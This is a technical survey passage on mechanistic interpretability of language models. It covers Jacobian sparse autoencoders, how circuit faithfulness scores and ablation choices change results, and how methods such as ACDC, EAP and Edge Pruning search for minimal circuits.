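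To find out how much this reduced faithfulness, they repeated the training with different values of λ. They measured the reduction as the rise in CE loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces an activation, divided by the rise when zeros replace it. If the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.1 and zeros raise it by 2, the ratio is 0.05.

At low values of λ, the SAEs were about as good as ordinary ones. In Pythia-410m, a λ of around 0.5 made the loss only slightly worse and left far fewer slopes above 0.01. In Pythia-70m, the best values of λ were around 1. Above 1, every measure of quality got worse in the tested layers of the two smaller models. A published value of λ is therefore only a starting point for another model or layer.

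Almost all the damage was in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but it may be that only some of the weights are constrained in scale. The slope formula contains the input SAE's decoder vectors, which have a fixed length, and the output SAE's encoder weights, which don't. Shrinking those encoder weights may be the easiest way to lower the penalty, but it would worsen the output reconstruction.

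Their main trade-off plot averages the loss scores of the two SAEs, which makes the damage to the output SAE look smaller than it is. If the ratio were 0.02 for the input SAE and 0.10 for the output SAE, the average would be 0.06, so it is better to report the two separately. Each score also tests the reconstruction at one place in the model, with all the connections intact, so it doesn't show whether the small slopes are safe to ignore.

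The features were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs, according to an automatic test in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where it is active. Some of the strongest connections also made sense. In one pair with slopes of about 0.4, both features respond to the part of a word that comes before "'t" in contractions such as "didn't" and "couldn't". Farnik and colleagues consider interpreting such pairs an open problem.

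### A control with random weights

A method for finding learned computation should find less of it in an untrained network. To test this, Farnik and colleagues replaced the weights of the Pythia models with random ones and retrained both kinds of SAE. A larger share of slopes exceeded the thresholds in the random models than in the trained ones. The Jacobian penalty also made a bigger relative difference in the trained models.

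Many measures of SAE quality fail this control. Farnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic interpretability scores were about the same for random and trained transformers. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) reports a similar failure for SAEs trained on a network that analyses sprays of particles produced by collisions. The standard quality metrics did not distinguish the trained network from an untrained copy.

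The result for Jacobians is more encouraging, but scale could account for part of it. The reader who raised the objection about stretched activations also describes a case in which training only shrinks the MLP's output. If the output were a tenth of its original size, a slope of 0.05 would become 0.005 and fall below the 0.01 threshold. Fixing the length of the decoder vectors doesn't prevent this, because the activations the SAE has to reconstruct are also smaller.

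The comparison of norms concerns the effect of the penalty, so it doesn't settle whether scale explains the difference between trained and random models. In reply to the comment, the post's author agreed that more data on this control would be useful and suggested dividing the slopes by their L4 or L∞ norm. The larger effect of the penalty in trained models is harder to explain by scale alone, because it comes from comparing two kinds of SAE within each model. But a fixed threshold still falls in a different part of each model's distribution of slopes. The control supports the claim that training makes these connections sparser, but it doesn't show by how much.

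### Slopes and large changes

A slope describes only the effect of small changes. In the drawing, if the first entry is −1, the neuron is inactive and the slope is 0, but raising the entry to 3 changes the output by −3. A count of large slopes would miss this connection.

Farnik and colleagues tested how often this happens by subtracting 1 from an active input feature, a large change given that the median activation is 2.5. If the connection is linear, the output feature changes by exactly the size of the slope. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the change nearly equaled the size of the slope for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. They also varied one input feature at a time over its normal range and plotted the effect on a single output feature. Of 10,000 curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to some point and then jumped to a straight line, and 2% had other shapes.

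This is good evidence that slopes describe most connections inside an MLP. It is weaker evidence about the strong connections, because the 97.7% includes many pairs whose slope and change are both close to zero, and those pairs are easy to predict.

In most of the failures, the slope is near zero but the output feature changes a lot. The input feature starts just above the point where the curve jumps, and subtracting 1 moves it into the flat part, where the output feature is off. A threshold count would leave these connections out. At a failure rate of 2.3%, up to 24 of the 1,024 pairs at a token would fail, which could be a sizeable fraction of the edges in a sparse graph.

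Each input feature has 32 active output features. If failures were independent, changing one input feature would have a 52% chance (1 − 0.977³²) of producing at least one failure. The real figure is probably lower, since failures are likely to cluster on output features close to switching off. The test includes only output features that were already active, so it can't detect a feature that switches on.

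Li (2026) measured both kinds of switch in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. If TopK keeps two features and a small change moves the scores from 3.00, 1.00 and 0.98 to 3.00, 0.99 and 1.01, the second feature drops from 1.00 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 1.01. The slopes predict that the second feature falls by 0.01 and the third does not change.

In five pairs of public TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li divided the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. For one pair in Pythia-70m, the slopes' predictions had a median error of 0.739. Using the slopes to update every feature's score and then applying TopK again reduced the error to 0.121.

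The slopes were therefore fairly accurate, and most of the error came from assuming that the same features would stay active. This assumption is usually safe for small changes. When Li reduced a feature by 10%, the error of the original slopes was 0.017. The error was also low for a pair of SAEs without TopK, at 0.075, even when a feature went to zero.

Li's SAEs are on either side of a whole transformer layer, including attention, and have no Jacobian penalty, so these percentages may not carry over to Jacobian SAEs. But the abrupt switches come from TopK, which Jacobian SAEs also use.

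Missing the switches may matter less for the model's output. On a test of subject-verb agreement, Li put the predicted feature activations back into the model and compared the effect on its preference for the right verb. The average error was 0.146 with the original slopes and 0.285 with the corrected predictions, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. The changes from features switching on and off add up to more than the actual change inside the model, and a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. Some of the switching is therefore a side effect of describing the model with SAEs.

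The restriction to active features also makes the graph depend on the random starting point of SAE training. Li trained several SAE pairs that differed only in their starting point and tried to rebuild one pair's graph from another's. Using all of the second pair's features recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared slopes, while using only the active ones recovered 47%. Most of the missing part involved features just below the TopK cutoff, whose slopes are zero by definition in a Jacobian SAE.

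### Cutting the connections

A more direct test is to remove the weak connections and see whether the model still works. Fillingham and colleagues did this for SAEs on a four-layer, 216,000-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare. They ranked the 262,144 possible connections between two SAEs by importance, using slopes averaged along a path from zero to each actual activation. They kept only the top-ranked connections, varying the number kept from one to all of them, and measured the KL divergence from the original model each time. Their score is the area under the resulting curve, so a low score means a few connections are enough to stay close to the original model's output.

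Summed over the four layers, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% lower than ordinary TopK SAEs, a modest gain for a method that trains directly for sparse connections. Their score was 24.5% lower in the second layer and 9.6% lower in the third, but 14% higher in the fourth. In the first layer it was seven times as high, though both kinds of SAE had small scores there. These figures use the best nonzero coefficient for each layer.

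Fillingham and colleagues also calculated the score relative to the model rebuilt from the SAEs, which largely removes the effect of poor reconstruction. The table gives both versions, in thousands, for two layers. Fillingham and colleagues' coefficients look smaller than those of Farnik and colleagues because they don't divide the L1 by k². With k = 32, a λ of 0.5 in Farnik and colleagues' notation is about 0.0005 in theirs.

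| Coefficient | Third layer, relative to original model | Third layer, relative to rebuilt model | Fourth layer, relative to original model | Fourth layer, relative to rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 157 | 103 | 135 | 39 |
| 0.0033 | 142 | 71 | 170 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 403 | 10 | 211 | 56 |

In the third layer, the strongest penalty reduced the score relative to the rebuilt model by about 90%, so very few connections were enough to reproduce the rebuilt model. But the rebuilt model had become such a poor copy that the score relative to the original more than doubled. In the fourth layer, both scores were higher with the penalty than without it, so penalising the slopes there did not reduce the number of connections that the model's predictions depended on.

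## Scoring how well a reduced graph reproduces the model

Fillingham and colleagues' results depended on whether they compared circuits with the original model or with the rebuilt one. A faithfulness score also depends on which outputs a researcher compares and on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. Two published scores with the same name can differ in all three of these choices.

### Reconstruction error

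The simplest check compares activations inside the model with their reconstructions. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between the two. It grows with the size of the activations, so *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) divides it by the error from always predicting the average activation. The normalized error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than predicting the average.

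MSE counts errors equally in every direction, but later layers may depend on some directions far more than others. Suppose the next layer multiplies one entry of the vector by 10 and another by 0.1, then adds the results. An error of 1 in either entry has the same effect on MSE, but an error in the first changes the weighted sum the next layer computes by 10, while an error in the second changes it by 0.1.

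Yan and colleagues factorised one matrix from GPT-2 small in two ways, each with a quarter as many nonzero weights as the original. The version that copied the weights as closely as possible had a relative weight error of 0.366, while the version that copied the matrix's outputs on real text had an error of 0.415. At high sparsity, the second approach preserved the model's predictions better, even though its weights were further from the original.

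MSE is still useful for tuning a single method, but it is a poor way to compare methods. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues varied the size of their SAEs and kept the number of active features fixed, MSE predicted the damage to the model's output well. It no longer did so when they changed the number of active features after training. At the same MSE, TopK SAEs also raised the model's loss less than other types of SAE did.

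### Rise in cross-entropy loss

A more direct test puts the reconstruction into the model and measures how much the CE loss rises. Researchers often convert the rise into a fraction of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (CE with zeros − CE with reconstruction) / (CE with zeros − CE of the original model)

Here "with zeros" means that zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means the loss hasn't risen, 0 means the reconstruction is no better than zeros, and a negative score means it is worse. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this formula, and Farnik and colleagues report 1 minus this score.

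Setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. An SAE with 16 million features that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a language model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. They argue that this compute comparison is the more natural measure.

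Bushnaq and colleagues calculate this figure, called pretraining compute recovered, from the original model's training curve. They find the point in training where the original model had the same loss as the reduced version, and report how much of the training was complete by then.

They apply it to a single decomposition with several masks. A mask is the factor that multiplies each subcomponent, where 1 keeps the subcomponent whole and 0 removes it. All versions below leave out the decomposition's remainder term.

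| Mask for each subcomponent | CE loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| 1 for every subcomponent | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between its causal importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if its causal importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if its causal importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Its causal importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
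| 1 if its causal importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The sparsity figure and the loss have to come from the same mask. The average of 205 active subcomponents per token counts those with a causal importance above 0, and the loss for that version is 2.94. The loss of 2.72 comes from a version that uses every subcomponent at every token, so it should not be paired with the figure of 205. Random masks do less damage than completely removing the unneeded subcomponents, probably because they leave about half of each one in place on average. Masks chosen to do as much damage as possible change the predictions far more.

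The rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 is large in terms of training, since the original model had already reached 3.02 after 8% of its training. Loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so most of the compute goes into small improvements. In this model, the last 73% of training lowered the loss by only 0.13. The version with a loss of 3.02 could still score high on loss recovered. If the fully ablated model guessed evenly among its 50,277 possible tokens, its loss would be 10.83, and the score would be (10.83 − 3.02) / (10.83 − 2.71) = 96%.

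Those small improvements can come from whole skills. Suppose a reduced graph lacks a skill that matters for 1% of tokens, and its loss on those tokens rises by 3. The probability it assigns to the correct token there falls to about a twentieth of what it was, but its average loss rises by only 0.03.

Pretraining compute recovered also has weaknesses. Bushnaq and colleagues note that comparing it across models assumes that the models used their compute about equally efficiently. If a small model is trained until its loss has almost stopped falling, a reduced graph with only slightly higher loss will lose most of its score. Many training runs also reduce the learning rate towards the end, which lowers the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run is worse than a model trained with a complete schedule on the same compute, so reading the score from the training curve can overstate it.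 A reduced graph may also have quite different abilities from an early checkpoint with the same average loss.

Few papers report this measure, and Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other result to compare theirs with, the 10% for GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 result came from an SAE that replaced the activations at a single layer, whereas their decomposition covers the whole of a much smaller model.

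### Scores for a single task

For a circuit meant to explain one task, an average over all text is too broad. Most researchers use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. After "The parents", this could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The logit difference isolates that choice but ignores every other token. If a circuit adds 5 to both logits, the difference stays the same even though both verbs become much more likely. KL divergence detects this change, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task, and it has no maximum, so a KL of 0.3 is hard to judge by itself.

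A logit difference also needs a scale. Arora and colleagues use the common normalised formula:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full-model score − fully ablated score)

The circuit score is the average logit difference when only the circuit is intact. The fully ablated score is the logit difference when every unit in the graph is ablated. If the circuit scores 2.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the full model 3.0, faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the fully ablated model scores 1.5 instead, the same circuit has a faithfulness of (2.5 − 1.5) / (3.0 − 1.5) ≈ 0.67.

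The circuit's output is the same in both cases, but the second score is lower because less of that output is due to the circuit. A baseline can rise like this if the replacement activations still push the model towards the right answer, for instance because they are averages over prompts that mostly have plural subjects. The formula becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the full model's score. With a baseline of 2.9, the same circuit would score −4. Areas under faithfulness curves have the same weakness, since every point on the curve is calculated from the baseline.

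Some papers don't subtract a baseline. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gives 2.5 / 3.0 = 0.83 in both cases. With this formula, an empty circuit would score 0.17 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so readers need the empty circuit's score to interpret any other score.

Yan and colleagues also leave out the baseline, and they divide by the rebuilt model's score instead of the original model's. If the original scores 3.0, the rebuilt model 2.0 and the circuit 1.8, the circuit recovers 90% of the rebuilt model's score but only 60% of the original's. To keep comparisons fair, they generally compare circuits from different rebuilt models only if the models' CE losses differ by at most 0.001 before any units are removed.

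### Scores above 1

A circuit scores above 1 when its logit difference is larger than the full model's. In the first example, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.5 would score 1.2. This happens when the ablated parts were lowering the full model's logit difference. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to new languages, warns that a high score from keeping only some attention heads can reflect the removal of interfering heads. A score of 1.2 is as far from a perfect match as 0.8, even though the circuit does better at the task than the model.

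*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports several scores for the same circuits, which shows how much the scores can disagree. Its method fine-tunes a model to need fewer connections for a task and to keep the original model's predictions. The table gives four of the 32 task-model combinations. The third column is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the original model chose the same answer.

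| Task and model | Accuracy | Same choice as original | KL from original | Normalised logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | 96% | 95% | 0.079 | 0.58 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 82% | 95% | 0.050 | 0.98 |
| Verb agreement, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 78% | 0.357 | 1.06 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 76% | 0.324 | 1.18 |

The name-completion circuit has the lowest normalised logit difference, but it almost always gives the same answer as the model because it still favours the right name, though by a smaller margin. The Qwen circuit has a nearly perfect normalised score but disagrees with the original model on more than a fifth of prompts. Fine-tuning could explain part of that disagreement, but the circuit's KL divergence from the fine-tuned model is also high, at 0.305.

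The second row shows why matching the model differs from doing the task well. The 82% accuracy is close to that of GPT-2 small itself, which gets about 19% of the agreement prompts wrong. A circuit with perfect accuracy would disagree with the model on all of those prompts, which would make it less faithful. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model or different ones.

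### Averages over prompts

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2 / 2.25 = 0.89, so the circuit looks slightly weak. Dividing for each prompt first gives 0.75 and 2, which average 1.38, so the circuit looks much too strong.

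Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this effect in the name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues, where averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores than taking the ratio of the averages. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model rates the two names almost equally, so that the denominator is close to zero.

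The ratio of averages avoids those extremes but can hide errors that cancel. A circuit that recovers 50% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 150% on the other half can average 100% without matching the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's results varied widely across prompts, matching GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

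### Necessity

The scores so far test sufficiency. To test necessity, Arora and colleagues apply the normalised formula to the model's score after ablating only the circuit. If that score is 1.0 in the first example, the result is (1.0 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. They call this measure completeness, and a perfect circuit scores 0 because nothing outside it can do the task. (Attribution graphs have a different score that is also called completeness.) Yan and colleagues instead report the drop in score, here 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, so a higher number is better.

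Ablating any large set of units harms a model somewhat, whether or not the units matter for the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for this with a random set of the same size and the same mix of components:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If a model's accuracy is 100% when intact, 90% without the random set, and 30% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.6. The uncorrected drop is 0.7.

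A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. If a model has two separate routes to the same answer, either one can do the task alone, and removing one leaves the other working.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as the KL divergence between the model and the circuit, so lower scores are better, whereas higher scores are better under the normalised formula. A faithfulness of 0.3 is fairly close by the KL definition but poor by the normalised formula.

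### What replaces the ablated parts

Every score for a circuit also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, which token positions to ablate and what value to substitute. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

Besides zero and the mean, a common replacement is a resampled value, which is the unit's activation on another prompt, usually a similar one with a different answer. Of the three, only zero removes the part of a unit's activation that is the same on every prompt.

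Zero may be far from any activation that the later layers normally receive. A mean can have the same problem. If a neuron is at 0 on half the prompts and at 2 on the other half, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Resampling avoids this for each unit separately, but it brings in information from another prompt, which may support the wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation changes which circuit a search method should find. They used a tiny transformer built directly from a known program. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every string. The edge is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys information the program needs, but not under resampling, which leaves the edge's value unchanged. Earlier researchers had tested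 three automatic search methods that use resampling, or an approximation of it, against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues ran all three methods on edges and compared the results with the resampling circuit, each method found it exactly.

The same question arises in the name-completion task. With zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences provides that part without the circuit, so it tests only the choice between names.

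The score also depends on whether nodes or edges are ablated. Ablating the nodes outside a circuit leaves every connection between the remaining nodes intact, including connections that aren't in the circuit, while ablating edges removes those too. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two on a copying task in five Pythia models. They took the edges common to circuits for rare and frequent words and kept either just those edges or every outgoing edge of the same components. Keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, so most of the largest model's apparent success came from connections outside the proposed circuit.

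Keeping more connections doesn't always improve a circuit's score. When Miller and colleagues defined the name-completion circuit by its edges instead of its nodes, its score rose substantially, presumably because some of the connections they removed had been lowering the model's preference for the right name.

Wang and colleagues published a score of 87% for this circuit. They used mean ablation of nodes and kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit needs it. Other reasonable combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Averaging the replacement values over more prompts raised the score. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

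Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend using edge ablation to test a circuit defined by edges. If a circuit is defined at certain token positions, they recommend testing it at those positions. But the choice of replacement value depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain.

Gao and colleagues used mean ablation in their work on weight-sparse transformers, though they acknowledge its faults. They found that resampling made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. This seems to conflict with the lower scores from resampling on the name-completion task. The difference is probably due to the text used to compute the mean. Miller and colleagues averaged over sentences that closely match the task, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged over general training text, which removes much more. The term "mean ablation"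 therefore doesn't fully specify a method unless the data used to compute the mean is also given.

Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which an irrelevant node must be replaceable by any value it takes on training text. This test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

### Whether the sensitivity persists

Later studies suggest that changing the ablation method often preserves comparisons between circuits, though it may change their scores. Yan and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 experiments with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, and their sparse units still needed fewer edges than the alternatives on all four tasks. Li and Subramani switched from zero to mean ablation for five models and six tasks. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of neurons, the correlation was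 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they chose the neurons. Their main conclusions held in every case.

Scores from zero and mean ablation can be highly correlated and still differ in size. The average necessity of one set of neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct was 0.49 with zero ablation and 0.36 with mean ablation. Li and Subramani also ablated only the circuit, a small part of the model. A sufficiency test for a small circuit ablates nearly everything else, so the choice of replacement values could matter much more.

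The sufficiency results of Bayat Makou and colleagues fit this explanation. Average accuracy in the four larger models was between 88% and 96% with resampling, which they had also used to find the circuits. With mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the models, and with zero ablation the largest models fell almost to chance. The ablation method had less effect on one of their main findings, that edges found only in the circuit for one range of word frequencies also helped on other words. Under mean ablation, these edges still gave other words 66% to 96% of the benefit.

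Senthil Kumar found equally large changes in circuits selected with resampling ablation. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit for completing Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B had an accuracy of zero, as did a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B. A 512-edge circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92%. Circuits from unmodified models were about as fragile when they left out a similar share of the edges, and those that withstood other ablation methods generally kept most of the graph. The smallest circuits are therefore likely to be the most sensitive to the ablation method.

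## Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Once researchers have chosen a faithfulness score, they can look for the smallest circuit that reaches a given value. They can't try every candidate, because even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges with attention heads and MLP layers as units, which gives 2^32,000 possible circuits. Every practical search is approximate, so the size of the circuit it finds is only an upper bound on the minimum.

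### Setting up the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers pick a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it, choose a metric and decide what the units of the graph are. Then they remove as much of the graph as they can.

Most searches also need a contrasting version of each prompt that leaves out the information the task depends on. In the "greater-than" task, for example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the contrasting prompt, the start year ends in 01, so almost any ending would be valid. The search removes an edge by resampling, which replaces the edge's signal with the one from the contrasting prompt.

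A search that compares paired prompts can miss parts of the model that process what both prompts share. In one task from Gao and colleagues, a model has to remember whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name changes from pair to pair but is the same in both prompts of a pair. Replacing the name's signal in one prompt with the signal from the other therefore changes nothing, so the search leaves out the part of the model that copies the name.

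In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue for replacing the removed parts of a model with their values from a contrasting prompt. If a search uses zeros or averages instead, it may assemble a new solution to the task rather than find the one the model uses. Values from a contrasting prompt push the model towards a different answer, so the remaining parts have to counteract that influence.

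Researchers then either look for the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen faithfulness score, or fix the circuit's size and look for the most faithful one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the first approach and raises the number of edges until faithfulness reaches 85%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes the second and reports circuits with 5% of the edges. Fixing the size doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. Two of that paper's name-completion circuits for GPT-2, each found and tested on prompts with one order of names, had faithfulness scores of −0.12 and 0.12.

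The choice of faithfulness target can change which model appears simpler. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compares an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one. At 70% faithfulness, the ordinary model had the smaller circuit. At 90%, it needed 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. At 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000. The paper disregards the 70% result because neither circuit reproduces the behaviour well enough at that level.

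The last step is to test the circuit on new prompts. A search that chooses among 32,000 edges using a few hundred prompts can easily keep edges that help only on those prompts. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* that earlier studies evaluated circuits on the prompts used to find them. In their own name-completion experiment, they used 200 prompts for the search, 200 for validation and 36,084 for the final test.

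### Removing, ranking and masking edges

ACDC, a method by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time. It removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.01 and the current circuit has a KL of 0.200, ACDC removes an edge when that raises the KL to 0.205, but keeps it when removal would raise the KL to 0.230.

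The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed about 77,000 edges from Pythia-410m using a threshold of 0.00025. The resulting circuit had a KL divergence of 0.285, more than 1,000 times the threshold.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But Conmy and colleagues found that it failed at some settings, and that in one case the result depended on the order it tested the edges in. This can happen when two edges carry the same signal. Removing one does no harm while the other remains, so ACDC discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other. ACDC is also slow because it has to run the model separately for each edge.

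*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates how much removing each edge would change the task score. EAP subtracts the edge's signal on the original prompt from its signal on the contrasting prompt, then multiplies the difference by the slope of the task score with respect to the edge's signal. If an edge carries 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrasting one, and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect of removing it is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. Estimating the effects of all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the k edges whose estimated effects are largest in absolute value.

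KL divergence doesn't work as the task score here because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been removed, so every slope is zero and every edge gets the same score. Researchers use the logit difference or a similar measure instead.

The estimates are rough. On a task about Python documentation, they were about twice as large as the true effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them (R² = 0.27). EAP also scores each edge as if all the others were in place. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, both can have slopes near zero, and EAP may drop both.

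A later version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts' signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a form of EAP-IG had the best average performance. But on their copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. Ranking edges separately can select a set that doesn't form a working path.

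Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, learns which edges to keep. Every edge has a mask z between 0 and 1, and the receiving unit gets

z × (signal on the original prompt) + (1 − z) × (signal on the contrasting prompt)

Training adjusts all the masks together to keep both the KL and the number of open edges low, while the model's weights stay fixed. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1. The sparsity setting used in training only roughly determines how many edges remain, so they have to be counted after rounding.

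Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on name completion in GPT-2 small, with each circuit keeping about 3.4% of the edges:

| Method | KL, 200 search prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 search prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a KL of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than guessing. At another setting, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit that had 2.65 times as many edges.

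Syed and colleagues had found EAP better than ACDC overall, but they measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had found by hand. A method can rank most of the correct edges near the top and still miss a few that the circuit needs to work.

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". It has 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges and an accuracy of 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. They found even a circuit of this size hard to interpret.

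Haider and colleagues learn masks for units, from whole layers down to single neurons, instead of for edges. On name completion in GPT-2, they removed 74% of the neurons in the first layer of the MLPs, while Edge Pruning removed none. But their circuit was less faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.466 compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning.

### Choosing a threshold from a sweep

ACDC needs a threshold, and the right value isn't known in advance. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the task of continuing a repeated sequence, where the model should predict "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". To choose a threshold for each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC with 11 values from 0.01 down to 0.000001, each about 2.5 times smaller than the last. They measured each circuit's size and its KL divergence on 225 validation prompts, then kept only the circuits on the Pareto frontier.

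Next, they discarded circuits that had less than 80% of the model's accuracy, a KL divergence of 0.5 or more, or a size outside the range they expected for that model. A person picked one threshold per model from those that produced the remaining circuits. They then ran new searches with these thresholds and scored the results on separate test prompts.

| Model | Edges at next lower threshold | Edges at chosen threshold | Edges at next higher threshold | KL at chosen threshold |
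|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 590 | 436 | 295 | 0.238 |
| Pythia-160m | 2,138 | 1,396 | 904 | 0.284 |
| Pythia-410m | 5,949 | 3,444 | 2,073 | 0.285 |
| Pythia-1b | 1,425 | 939 | 551 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 3,770 | 2,097 | 1,197 | 0.499 |

Moving one step in either direction changes the size a lot. The number of edges falls by a factor of two to three from the lower neighbour to the higher one. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether circuits found on one group of words also work on others, and that result was much more stable, changing by at most 5.5 percentage points.

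The table is a poor basis for comparing the models because their circuits have different KLs. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have graphs of the same size, and the larger model's circuit has about 1,300 fewer edges, but its KL is much higher and only just under the limit of 0.5. A slightly stricter limit would have required a different threshold, probably one that gives a larger circuit. It is better to compare circuit sizes at a fixed KL and let the threshold vary between models.

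*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image models, reports that its circuit sizes depend on the ablation method, the strength of the sparsity penalty and a final trimming step.

### Methods that win at some sizes and lose at others

A comparison at one size can also mislead, because the curves of two search methods may cross. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Its method searches without contrasting prompts. It mixes each unit's activation with random noise with the same mean and spread as the unit's usual activations. Training determines how much noise each unit can take while the model's output stays close to the original, and the circuit consists of the units that can take the least.

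In tests on GPT-2's attention heads, the ranking depended on both the task and the size of the circuit:

| Task | Few heads | Many heads |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | IBCircuit better than its rivals | IBCircuit worse above 90 heads |
| Greater-than | IBCircuit worse than ACDC | About equal above 70 heads |

If circuits were compared at only one small size, IBCircuit would look better on the first task and ACDC on the second. Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder for their method because it has many valid answers. When they searched for edges instead of heads, IBCircuit did better than ACDC and EAP on both tasks.

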